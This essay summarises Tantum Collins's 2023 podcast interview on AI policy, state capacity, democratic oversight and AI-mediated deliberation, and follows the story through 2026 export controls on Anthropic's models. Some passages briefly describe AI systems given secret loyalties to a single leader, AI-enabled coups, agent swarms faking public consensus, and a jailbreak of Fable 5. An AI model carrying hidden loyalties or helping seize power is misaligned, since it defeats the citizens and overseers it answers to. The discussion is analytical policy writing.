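# Tantum Collins on the 80,000 Hours podcast: AI, democracy and US–China competition

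## Tantum Collins and US AI policy in mid-2023

Tantum Collins, usually called Teddy, is a researcher and former US official who has worked on artificial intelligence at a leading laboratory and in the White House. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), host Robert Wiblin interviews Collins for three hours on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems.

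Collins worried most that AI could increase state capacity (a government's ability to do things such as gather information, deliver services and monitor people) faster than democratic oversight, the means by which citizens direct and correct their government. The worst such outcome is autocratic lock-in, in which technology makes an unaccountable government very hard to remove or reform. He hoped AI might also help governments consult the public, perhaps by feeding people's views into a social choice function, a rule that combines many people's preferences into one collective decision. He thought the picture of an arms race with China was only partly right, and he stressed diffusion, the spread of a technology through a country's economy and armed forces, as distinct from its invention.

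### Career and date of the interview

Collins arrived at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, knowing almost nothing about AI, and stayed five and a half years. He ended as research lead of its Meta-Research team, which applied machine learning to how research is run. The team tracked which subfields were growing and built a tool that recommended new papers to colleagues. He was also a non-resident fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's *Tantum Collins* lists degrees in global affairs, international relations and the philosophy of science, as well as proficiency in Mandarin. It also lists *Team of Teams*, a bestseller about US special operations in Iraq that he wrote with General Stanley McChrystal.

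In 2021 and 2022 he worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where, according to GovAI's *Tantum Collins*, he oversaw issues related to AI and national security. He then planned to spend a year at Harvard studying how machine learning could serve democratic government, but the White House asked him back. From 2023 to 2025 he worked on AI at the National Security Council. His title there was Director for Technology and National Security, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*. He now runs an AI research startup, and he wrote about China again in a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

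The episode came out on 12 October 2023 but was recorded in July. Wiblin mentions that "a few days ago" OpenAI promised 20% of its compute (the chips and processing power that train and run AI models) to research on controlling superintelligent systems, a promise it made on 5 July. The conversation therefore took place well before President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October. Collins had left government about six months earlier and expected to be back in Washington within weeks, but he had not yet started the new job and spoke "100% as a private citizen".

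### What Washington took seriously

Collins said that in the sliver of Washington he had seen, attention to AI had risen sharply over a couple of years, and a growing share of it went to risks. Officials were more receptive to concerns about misuse, such as terrorists using an AI model to help make a pathogen, because these fitted work they already did. They had tracked biological and chemical weapons for decades, and the US had built a large apparatus for watching non-state groups after the attacks of September 2001. COVID-19 had also made people more aware of pandemics.

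It was harder to persuade policymakers to worry about misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI kills everyone to make more paperclips, and Collins thought that a policymaker new to the field would probably not take someone who opened with it very seriously. The same worry could be explained in familiar terms. Anyone who delegates a task has to set a target, and the person or agency doing the work may pursue the target at the expense of the task's purpose. Governments constantly face this problem in their own departments and in the incentives they set for companies. Officials also understood particular failures, such as a model that turned out to be racist though nobody intended it. Collins guessed that many times more people worried about such failures than would call alignment a general priority.

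### Who was responsible

Nobody in the US government was responsible for thinking about AI as a whole. Collins gave several reasons: AI was new to government, it was too general to fit the way departments divide up subjects, and government had done little to drive the previous decade of progress in machine learning.

Collins named two main groups in the White House. OSTP, which had a small AI team, a national security team and a science and society team, tended towards long-range plans. The National Security Council's technology team was closer to senior leaders' decisions, so it was more reactive. Outside the White House, he listed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, Congress and the Department of Energy, whose role in nuclear security gives it far more money and authority than its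 name suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed a new agency for AI, but Collins did not know whether anything would come of it.

Wiblin then asked who would have the authority to go into the labs and lock down dangerous software if a disaster persuaded everyone that the government had to do so. Collins said he had never worked on the question directly, but he had read about the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private companies to produce what national defence requires. (He recalled its use in the Second World War, but Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. President Trump used it for ventilators in 2020.) According to the analysis he had read, the act would probably not let a president force AI companies to do certain research or to stop it.

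Other powers depended on the kind of incident. One set of agencies would handle a cybersecurity vulnerability, while physical harm might involve anyone from the local fire department to the FBI or the National Guard. Collins called these authorities "totally fragmented", because nobody had designed them with AI in mind. He was fairly optimistic that someone could act in an emergency, after a good deal of initial confusion over which power to use. Responding would be easier if the lab wanted help.

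### What he wanted government to do

Collins thought nearly everyone could support most of his proposals. He wanted labs and officials to talk more, since they used different vocabularies and worked thousands of miles apart. He also wanted public funding for a wide range of research, including the alignment of future systems, present-day ethics, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). He made the usual argument for funding public goods, that companies will fund less of this work than society needs because they cannot capture most of the benefit. Safety and ethics researchers sometimes saw themselves as competing for the same money, and he thought more funding would ease that rivalry.

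Collins said more about standards and certification. Cars and drugs must pass legal tests before the public can use them, and in other fields independent bodies set standards that non-experts can rely on. AI had almost no equivalent of either. Collins was open to binding rules, third-party checks or something like a nutrition label, and had no firm view on which should come first, though he warned that industry might capture a private certifier. NIST had just issued a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. He said companies found it useful because a compliance officer at a mid-sized firm looking for guidance would otherwise face a thousand papers on AI ethics.

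Even a very competent technocracy would worry Collins if it left the public out, because AI could affect so much of people's lives. One method he favoured for involving the public was the citizens' assembly, in which a group chosen by lot to resemble the population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. He was also still working with former DeepMind colleagues on using language models for deliberation.

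He also wanted the United States to admit more skilled immigrants. Many people who could contribute want to move there but cannot get through its immigration system, which he called baroque. He conceded one safety objection, that more talent might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. He said reform was politically difficult because both parties favour skilled immigration, so each holds it back as a bargaining chip for other changes it wants in immigration law.

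Collins also suggested privacy-preserving machine learning, which covers methods for training or examining a model without exposing the underlying data. Hospitals could pool scans to improve tumour detection without handing patient records to a company. An inspector might check the size of a training run, or what a model can do, without collecting any other information. The methods required a lot of computing power, and he wanted more work on reducing that requirement.

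### Safety against openness

The harder policies increased security but reduced openness and competition. Collins said that someone very worried about extinction will prefer a few consolidated developers working closely with the government, while someone who thinks the risk is remote will care more about open science and giving small firms access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Such openness has historically gone along with healthy, open societies. The conflict is sharper for digital goods because they are so easy to share. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. Collins had recently run the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, on his own laptop.

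Wiblin thought the dispute depended largely on how likely AI was to cause extinction. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it makes sense to put openness first and stop any one group from becoming too powerful; if it is 1 in 2, competition law looks trivial. Collins partly agreed. He compared the dispute to the American debate over guns, where almost nobody wants to allow private hydrogen bombs or ban kitchen knives, and where to draw the line between them is partly a question of evidence. But there is plenty of data on gun deaths and none on AI extinction. Wiblin mentioned a recent exercise in which skilled forecasters and experts on AI and extinction had discussed the risk at length without converging. Collins thought better safety benchmarks might help, though he was not convinced that they would.

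He also resisted basing every decision on the number. Many people in the past believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and a society that set aside its other values each time would have ended up much worse off. This is a fair reason to distrust claims of emergency in general, but it doesn't help much in identifying the rare true one. Collins offered no rule for that beyond updating on evidence from research and bringing together people who disagree.

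### What followed

Collins had welcomed OpenAI's pledge. He admired Jan Leike, who led the company's safety work, and had no reason to doubt that the pledge was sincere, but he noted that corporate pledges often look different once someone examines how they are carried out. In May 2024 Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute, and *Fortune* magazine reported that it had never received the promised 20%.

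The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published in October 2022, set out what people should be able to expect from automated systems. Collins liked it and hoped that law or regulation would eventually make it binding on companies, but it remained a statement of principles. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government, though this requirement did not let the government stop a lab. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

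The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department is the closest thing to the trusted tester Collins wanted. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given the center models to test before release since 2024, and that many other leading labs have since agreed to do the same. Participation is voluntary. The tests mostly serve governments and developers, so the ordinary users Collins had in mind still have little information to rely on.

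### The June 2026 withdrawal order

In early June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Under Section 3(c), which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the most important clause, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

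Within days the Commerce Department used other means to stop a release, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available version of it, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no specific security concern. It understood the issue to be a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, which consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws and that such a strict standard would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that government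 should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute.

The administration gave a different account. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns, which had damaged trust. If that is right, the company's conduct, as well as the flaw, led to the export controls.

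The legal basis was uncertain. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that this covers a chatbot's users, who have at most potential access to outputs that do not exist yet. The Commerce Department could have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Collins had foreseen that the government would use a power designed for another purpose and that there would be confusion about whether it applied. But he and Wiblin had been imagining a disaster after which everyone agreed on the need to act, and in June 2026 the danger itself was in dispute.

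On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not want this process to become the long-term default. Four days later, Commerce lifted the 18-day-old controls on Anthropic in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

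Think tanks with quite different politics concluded that the US now had a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the supposedly voluntary programme as a de facto preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, reaches much the same conclusion. The James Madison Institute had warned that any such choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Collins had weighed this risk of consolidation against safety.

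The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to obtain information about it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

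## The 2023 argument that AI could let government outgrow democratic control

Collins's main worry starts from his argument in Wiblin and Harris that governments now make far more decisions than they used to, while the amount of guidance the public gives them has barely changed. People vote about as often as they did decades or even centuries ago, and a ballot still reduces everything a voter thinks to a mark or two. Wiblin added that an eighteenth-century government might know roughly how many people lived in its capital and very little about the rest of the country, so nobody could expect it to run schools, hospitals or a welfare state.

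Collins thought most of this growth in state capacity was good, but democracies had already lost some oversight as a result, and AI could take both trends much further. With AI, a government could monitor more, predict better and perhaps control complex systems that no ministry can manage today. AI might also give citizens better ways to steer government, but Collins saw no guarantee that such tools would emerge, so he wanted people to work on them deliberately. One likely reason for the imbalance, which he did not state, is that a government has much less motive to buy software that limits its own power than software that catches tax fraud.

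Another way to keep the balance would be to limit state capacity. Collins did not want that, and complained that democracies were missing chances to do things on time and at a reasonable cost. *State capacity and authoritarianism* (2024), a post on the blog Interfluidity, argues that an ineffective state is also dangerous, because people who feel nothing can get done start looking for a strongman to break the gridlock.

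Collins compared this to AI alignment. The more capable an AI system is, the more it matters whether its goals are good, and he thought the same was true of a state. State capacity can serve any goal. The Niskanen Center's *Good data on good government* points out that a state could score highly on capacity by efficiently carrying out ethnic cleansing.

The comparison is weaker in two ways. First, a state answers to millions of people who disagree, so "the popular will" is a much less definite target than the instructions a company gives its model. Second, a state consists largely of people, who can leak information, resign or refuse an order, and this matters a great deal for autocratic lock-in.

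### Settlers on Mars

To think about what better oversight would look like, Collins imagined that he, Wiblin and 100 other people were on the first ship to settle Mars. They had all of today's technology and had to choose a form of government. Some possible designs would be awful, some would be mixed, and a few might strike almost everyone as better than any government on Earth.

The exercise is meant to separate the parts of democracy that people value from the parts that old technology made necessary. The security researcher Bruce Schneier uses an alien planet for the same purpose in *Reimagining Democracy* (2025), where he calls representative government a hack for getting round the technological limits of the eighteenth century, when travel and communication were hard. An imaginary setting also helps people argue calmly. Democracy Chronicles' *Designing Mars Democracy* recounts that the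 Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore had her students write a constitution for Mars after earlier assignments on the US constitution had sometimes ended in unbridgeable disputes. The students did not copy the usual model of an elected parliament.

Collins developed the idea in a series of essays, also called *Democracy on Mars*. In *Democracy on Mars 3* he describes two main uses of AI. An AI adviser would talk with a voter about what they want, point out conflicts (such as wanting both lower taxes and better schools) and recommend how to vote. An AI representative would help write the laws, bargaining with everyone else's representatives on the voter's behalf. He also suggests letting people vote more often on specific laws, or give their vote to someone they trust and take it back at any time. He doubts that everyone would enjoy this, since most people don't bother to fill in online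 surveys.

Collins admitted that the real world is messier than his Mars scenario. The largest difference is probably that his settlers have no government yet, while on Earth most of the people who would have to approve a new system hold power under the old one.

### How much a ballot carries

Collins said that a ballot carries "one or two bits" of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a vote between two candidates carries at most 1 bit and a vote among five carries at most about 2.3. A full ranking of five candidates can carry up to about 6.9 bits, because there are 120 possible orders.

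These figures are maximums. In a safe seat where nine in ten voters back the same party, a vote carries only about 0.47 bits on average, because most votes are predictable. Counting the votes then discards nearly all of this information. If 150 million people choose between two candidates, their ballots hold up to 150 million bits. The final tally holds at most about 27 bits, and the winner's name, which is the only binding part, holds 1 bit.

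Ordinary language carries much more information than a vote. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-letter complaint about a dangerous junction contains perhaps 200 times as much information as a two-way vote. That information is also more useful. Collins's essay points out that a ballot doesn't record why voters prefer an option, what they would give up for it, or how long they have held the opinion. Friends planning a holiday can sort out budgets, dates and diets in one short conversation, and would do much worse with a series of ballots.

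A two-way vote gives a government one bit of information. If the government makes 1,000 important decisions in a term, that is a thousandth of a bit per decision. If AI lets it make 10,000, that falls to a ten-thousandth. The numbers of decisions are invented, but this is the ratio Collins had in mind. Even that one bit may contain little information about policy. *Is Your Vote Losing Value?*, an article in the *IDS Bulletin*, notes that large proportions of voters vote to express their identity or values and are not mainly trying to influence the result.

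### What the bit count leaves out

Elections also remove bad rulers, which takes very little information. Politicians who expect to face the voters may behave better for years beforehand, and the number of bits on the ballot doesn't measure that effect. Anyone who thinks democracy's main purpose is to remove governments peacefully will therefore find Collins's ratio much less alarming.

It doesn't remove the worry, though. Voters give a single verdict on everything a government did over four or five years, so a few popular decisions can get it re-elected despite many unpopular ones, and the more it does, the more unpopular decisions it can make without losing office. Voters also have to know whom to blame. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, warn that AI could make it unclear whether a person or a machine made a decision that went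 wrong. An airline has already argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for the bad advice it gave a customer.

Besides voting, citizens can reach their government through newspapers, opinion polls, public consultations and letters to legislators, which carry far more information than ballots do. Collins responds in a footnote to his essay that polls do not bind a government as votes do. Dictators also run polls, and many worry a lot about the results, but this does not make them accountable. Courts can bind a government, but they enforce existing law, and Collins notes that legal action takes money, lawyers and a familiarity with official language that most people lack. This leaves a narrower version of his complaint, that few channels both carry a lot of information and bind the government, and those that do are hard to use.

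AI may also make the richer channels less reliable. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that can infiltrate online communities and fabricate a consensus. Such a swarm could flood an open consultation with invented citizens far more easily than it could cast false votes, since each ballot belongs to a registered person. But voter registration is also vulnerable. Summerfield and colleagues mention EagleAI, a tool that lets American activists challenge voters' registrations in bulk on thin evidence. These challenges could overwhelm election officials if they arrive just before a deadline.

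### Accuracy against a procedure people can check

Collins thought that if an AI system could learn what everyone wanted, people would have to make choices that old technology had previously determined for them.

One is how far to trade understanding for performance. Anyone can understand that the candidate with the most votes wins, but ranked-choice voting already confuses some people. In *Democracy on Mars 5*, Collins compares this trade-off to one in statistics, where a linear regression is easier to understand than a neural network but often predicts less well. A system that talks with millions of people and then drafts a law might serve them better than a ballot, but the losers could always claim that it had left out their views.

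Wiblin raised a more basic objection about who makes the system. Someone could substitute a machine that takes lengthy input from every citizen but always produces the result its owner wants. Collins agreed that this was a serious problem and also asked who validates the system. He pointed out that people had said much the same about Dominion's voting machines after the 2020 election, and that even a hand count requires trust in the people counting. More hopefully, people board planes they don't understand and live under laws that nobody has read in full.

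The comparison with planes is not very reassuring, because passengers and airlines both want the plane to land safely, and everyone can see when it doesn't. In politics, people want different results, and a rigged law can look just like an honest one. A hand count at least lets rival parties watch in person. Collins's own essay proposes dedicated voting machines, kept off the public internet, with both paper and electronic audits, and advises against internet voting with current technology.

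Even if no one tampers with it, an AI adviser that helps people find contradictions in their views may end up persuading them of new views, and Collins did not know where to draw the line between the two.

### The living and the dead

Existing law mostly reflects the wishes of people who have died. Legislatures can reconsider only a small part of it each year, so a country can have either a wide-ranging state that relies on old laws or a tiny one with perhaps three laws that it renews every year. People have occasionally proposed that all laws expire, but no legislature could keep up with the renewals.

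AI could remove this limit by continuously revising every law to match the preferences of the country's current residents. Collins was not sure this would be desirable. There are old arguments for respecting the decisions of earlier generations that have nothing to do with practicality. Some laws are also useful because they are hard to change. A right to free speech protects an unpopular minority only if the right can survive when public opinion turns against it. Collins lists minority rights and individual freedoms among the parts of democracy that popular control does not cover.

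The same tools would reopen the question of who should have a say. Children's limited knowledge of policy, a common reason for denying them the vote, would matter less if they could tell an AI system what they care about. Collins suggests that non-citizens could have a say in some decisions but not others, and that AI might represent animals, rivers or future generations, though it would have to guess at many of their interests. It would also have to choose between what people want now and what would be good for them in the long run.

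### Why full information does not settle the decision

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences would leave open how to combine them, which is a question of fairness. Suppose policy A gives three citizens utilities of 9, 9 and 1, where utility measures how much each person values a result, and policy B gives each of them 5. Policy A has the higher average utility, 6.3 to 5, and would win a majority vote. Policy B is better under maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, because its lowest utility is 5 rather than 1. Neither policy would pass if consensus were required.

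Collins says in a footnote that he means utility in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived it from the gambles a person would accept. A scale of this kind has no natural unit, so multiplying all of the third citizen's numbers by ten doesn't change that person's choices. But policy A then becomes (9, 9, 10) and policy B becomes (5, 5, 50). The average now favours B, by 20 to 9.3, and maximin favours A, by 9 to 5. Both results are reversed, although nobody's preferences have changed. So before an AI system could apply either rule, somebody would have to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's, and people's choices don't provide enough information to decide that.

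Collins never claimed that it could. He said his "inner techno-optimist" liked to treat democracy as a problem of information, but his "inner pragmatist" found the idea horrific. He called the description almost certainly reductive and inaccurate. In his essay, he argues that democracy should also bring communities together and teach people to respect one another, and that a platform that only collects individuals' preferences does neither. He preferred to experiment with new tools alongside old institutions, as architects do when they add a modern wing to an old building. Wiblin normally thinks ignorance of solutions is a bigger problem in politics than who holds power, but even he was alarmed by the idea of a machine that decides what the law should be.

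### Could an established democracy become autocratic?

Wiblin asked whether AI surveillance might be abused in countries like the US and the UK, as well as in existing autocracies. Collins said he was "certainly not worried in the medium term" that either country would become autocratic, though he didn't say how long that was. He was concerned instead that these countries would miss chances to make government more effective and more democratic, and that autocracies would gain on democracies worldwide.

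A year later he put his name to a less relaxed account. *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (Summerfield et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) lists "Teddy Collins" among its 23 authors. In the 2024 version, they call it a major concern that AI could concentrate excessive power in the hands of political leaders or parties, and say AI could speed up democratic backsliding or guard against it. The paper contains no prediction about the US or the UK. With so many authors, it is hard to know how much of this reflects a change in Collins's own view.

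Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) challenge his confidence most directly in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. Their argument is about people's power to refuse. Their summary post, *AI-enabled coups*, says that even dictators today rely on soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. Ordinary citizens have had similar leverage. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that modern states came to need their people's taxes, work and military service, which gave citizens many ways to put pressure on governments that ignored them. AI that can do the work and the fighting would weaken both kinds of leverage.

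Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, and would not refuse an order as soldiers or officials might.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that a government relied on systems which really served another person.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning or cyber offence.

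They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. In 2023 Wiblin used a military coup as an analogy to explain why a misaligned AI might seize power. In April 2025 he discussed actual coups with Davidson in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025). They considered three routes: subverting the existing armed forces, building a private AI-controlled force, and winning an election and then using AI to dismantle checks and balances.

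This exposes a gap in Collins's argument. He treats oversight mainly as a flow of information, although he does say it must be binding. A ruler who no longer needs anyone's cooperation could ignore citizens even if they explained in perfect detail what they want. The coup scenarios are a reason to worry about established democracies, but they don't show how likely a coup is. They also depend on AI systems that surpass the best human experts, so they contradict Collins only if his medium term lasts until such systems exist.

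In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, the sociologist Gina Neff (2025) finds the danger in how companies and governments already use AI. She argues that AI tends towards centralisation and control, and notes that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. She also describes British police using live facial recognition on the streets of London, at a Beyoncé concert and at a Formula One race. Her evidence is better at showing what the industry looks like now than what the technology makes inevitable, since different competition policy could produce a different market. The police cameras fit Collins's argument rather well, because they gave the state a new power over people in public places while people's means of controlling the state stayed much the same.

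Government can also act too fast for oversight to keep up, even without much help from AI. Democracy Journal's *Rethinking State Capacity*, from early 2026, cites the Trump administration's speed in imposing the Florida detention centre known as Alligator Alcatraz on an unwilling community, sending masked police and troops into cities, and increasing surveillance. These actions don't make the US an autocracy in the sense Collins meant, which was a country like China, but they suggest that a country can lose a good deal of democratic control without becoming one.

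The political philosopher Danielle Allen, whose Harvard group Collins was working with in 2023, is much more worried about the United States than he was. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Allen*, she says that she and the economist E. Glen Weyl see two dangers for democracies: false information could make it impossible for the public to govern itself, and control of money, data and surveillance could concentrate power in a few hands. She says the concentration has already happened. In her view, money in politics and the erosion of voting rights have allowed oligarchic groups to capture American institutions through deals with technology companies.

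Allen does not think AI makes this unavoidable. Europe has regulated the companies better, through its data protection law and its AI Act, so she regards the failure as specifically American. She wants a new era of trust-busting and a bill of rights against the powers of AI. But she would start by restoring voting rights and removing corruption, because designing rules for technology companies is of little use while the companies' political allies decide whether to adopt those rules.

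## Using AI to consult the public, from 2022 to 2026

Wiblin complained to Collins that about 10,000 scientists, many of whom believed they were about to transform the world, had never asked everyone else for permission. A subsistence farmer in Mozambique might have their life radically changed without any say. Collins agreed. In Wiblin and Harris, he answers the common objection that AI is too complicated for the public to decide on by separating two kinds of judgement. He says people can judge fairly well how much they would value different future worlds described to them. They find it much harder to tell which policies lead to which world, so they sometimes vote against their own interests by mistake.

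Collins thought well-run discussion could help people connect the two, with or without AI. Wiblin favoured a jury of 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen people, paid to study AI full time for months or years. He expected the jurors to find that the experts disagree and to be unable to tell who was right. He thought everyone was already in that position.

### Futarchy

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes giving the two judgements to different institutions. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would choose the policies. The measure might start from GDP and add things like health, leisure, inequality and the environment.

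For each proposal, traders would bet on what this measure will be if the government adopts it and what it will be if the government doesn't. Suppose they expect a welfare index of 104 with a new tax and 101 without it. The tax would become law, bets on the world without it would be cancelled, and the remaining bets would pay out some years later, once officials had measured welfare. People who know little about tax would lose money, so they would have a reason to stay out. Hanson points out that orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. But printer sales are easy to count, whereas people would keep arguing about how to measure national welfare.

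Collins liked the idea in principle but thought that in practice values and predictions are "almost hopelessly intertwined". Someone may want less immigration for its own sake, for example, or because they believe it would raise wages. In the first case, immigration belongs in the welfare measure. In the second, only wages belong there, and traders should judge whether immigration affects them. Many voters could not say which reason was theirs. Collins thought a good conversation could help them work it out, and saw this as one of the main uses of a citizens' assembly.

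### Alignment assemblies and Taiwan

Collins gave two examples that needed little or no advanced AI. The Collective Intelligence Project had run "alignment assemblies", which ask large and ideally representative groups what worries them about AI. These used an online platform but otherwise worked much like other citizens' assemblies. Taiwan had held a large public consultation on how to regulate ride-sharing services such as Uber.

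In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Andrew Sorota describes vTaiwan, the platform used to consult the public on ride-sharing. It uses machine learning to sort thousands of comments and show where people agree and where they still disagree, but it makes no recommendations. Sorota, who heads research at the office of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, says the resulting policies had broad support, largely because citizens had helped make them.

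Tools of this kind can include many people, but mostly in a shallow way. On Polis, one of the best known, participants post short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that such systems can do little with the reasons people give. Citizens' assemblies allow deeper discussion, but they are expensive and involve few people. One in Ireland led to the referendum that removed the constitutional limits on abortion. Language models might make it possible to hear from many people and take in their reasons.

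### DeepMind's first consensus model

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, to read several people's opinions on a political question and write a statement they could all accept. Collins was not an author. The team recruited 3,211 people in Britain, mostly in groups of four or five, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla then wrote 16 candidate statements, and a second model, the reward model, predicted from each person's opinion how much they would agree with each statement.

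To choose among the candidates, the team combined these predictions with a social welfare function:

W_α(u₁, …, uₙ) = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, and α is the weight the function gives to equality. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. As α grows towards infinity, the result approaches the score of the least satisfied person, as in the maximin rule. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so its limit, the geometric mean, is used instead. In the earlier example of policies A (9, 9, 1) and B (5, 5, 5), B has the higher geometric mean, 5 to 4.3.

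In the experiment, however, the choice of function did not reliably change the average rating or the strongest dissenter's rating. That may be because all 16 candidates were attempts at consensus and so differed little from one another.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the trained model's statements to those from versions of Chinchilla that had only received instructions. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, though those opinions had not been written as consensus statements. About half of the rounds began with some disagreement, and in 40.8% of these, everyone at least weakly agreed with at least one of the model's statements.

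### The Habermas Machine

Collins co-wrote the follow-up, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), which credits him with work on the methodology. The team collected its data between January and August 2023, so this was very probably the project he told Wiblin he was still working on. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

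The procedure takes about 15 minutes for each question:

1. About five participants each write a private opinion, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A version of Chinchilla writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each participant would rank them.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several statements.
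5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the group's favourite.
6. The system writes new statements that take account of the critiques. Participants rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

Rankings replaced the welfare function used in 2022. A welfare function has to weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that people could exploit this by exaggerating. A ranking doesn't record the strength of a preference, so there is nothing to exaggerate, but it also can't show that one person cares far more than the rest. The voting rule, the Schulze method, also stops similar statements from splitting the vote. If ten of the 16 candidate statements were nearly identical, a simple count of first choices could divide their supporters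 and let a less popular statement win.

#### Comparison with human mediators

In 75 groups of six, the team picked one person at random to act as mediator, trained them, and promised a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but people still agreed with them more after the team adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

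The machine's win over amateur mediators was modest. Neither side could use critiques in this test, and no professional mediators took part. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the machine's speed, since it needed seconds and the humans needed several minutes.

#### Effect on agreement

The team measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group that splits 80 to 20 on a question scores 60. Across the three main sets of groups, the score rose by about eight points on average. A group can gain eight points if only four in every 100 people switch sides, so most people did not switch. In one set, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

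In a separate set of 75 groups, members only read and rated each other's opinions, without a mediator, and their agreement score did not change. But an exploratory analysis found a similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

Most of the 5,734 participants were volunteers from an online research platform. To test a more representative sample, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023, and agreement rose again. Support for sending fewer people to prison went from 60% to 75%, and support for encouraging national pride went from 42% to 57%, but views on Brexit did not change.

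### Agreement is not correctness

In the same assembly, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, although nobody had presented evidence about asylum. The sessions left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly ordinarily hears, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If participants share a false belief, it can write a false statement that they are likely to agree with. The team found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts, but that does not show that the new opinions were better.

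Collins thought people needed help predicting where policies lead, and he hoped AI could provide it. The Habermas Machine doesn't do that. It shows that AI can help people agree on a text, which is an easier but still useful task.

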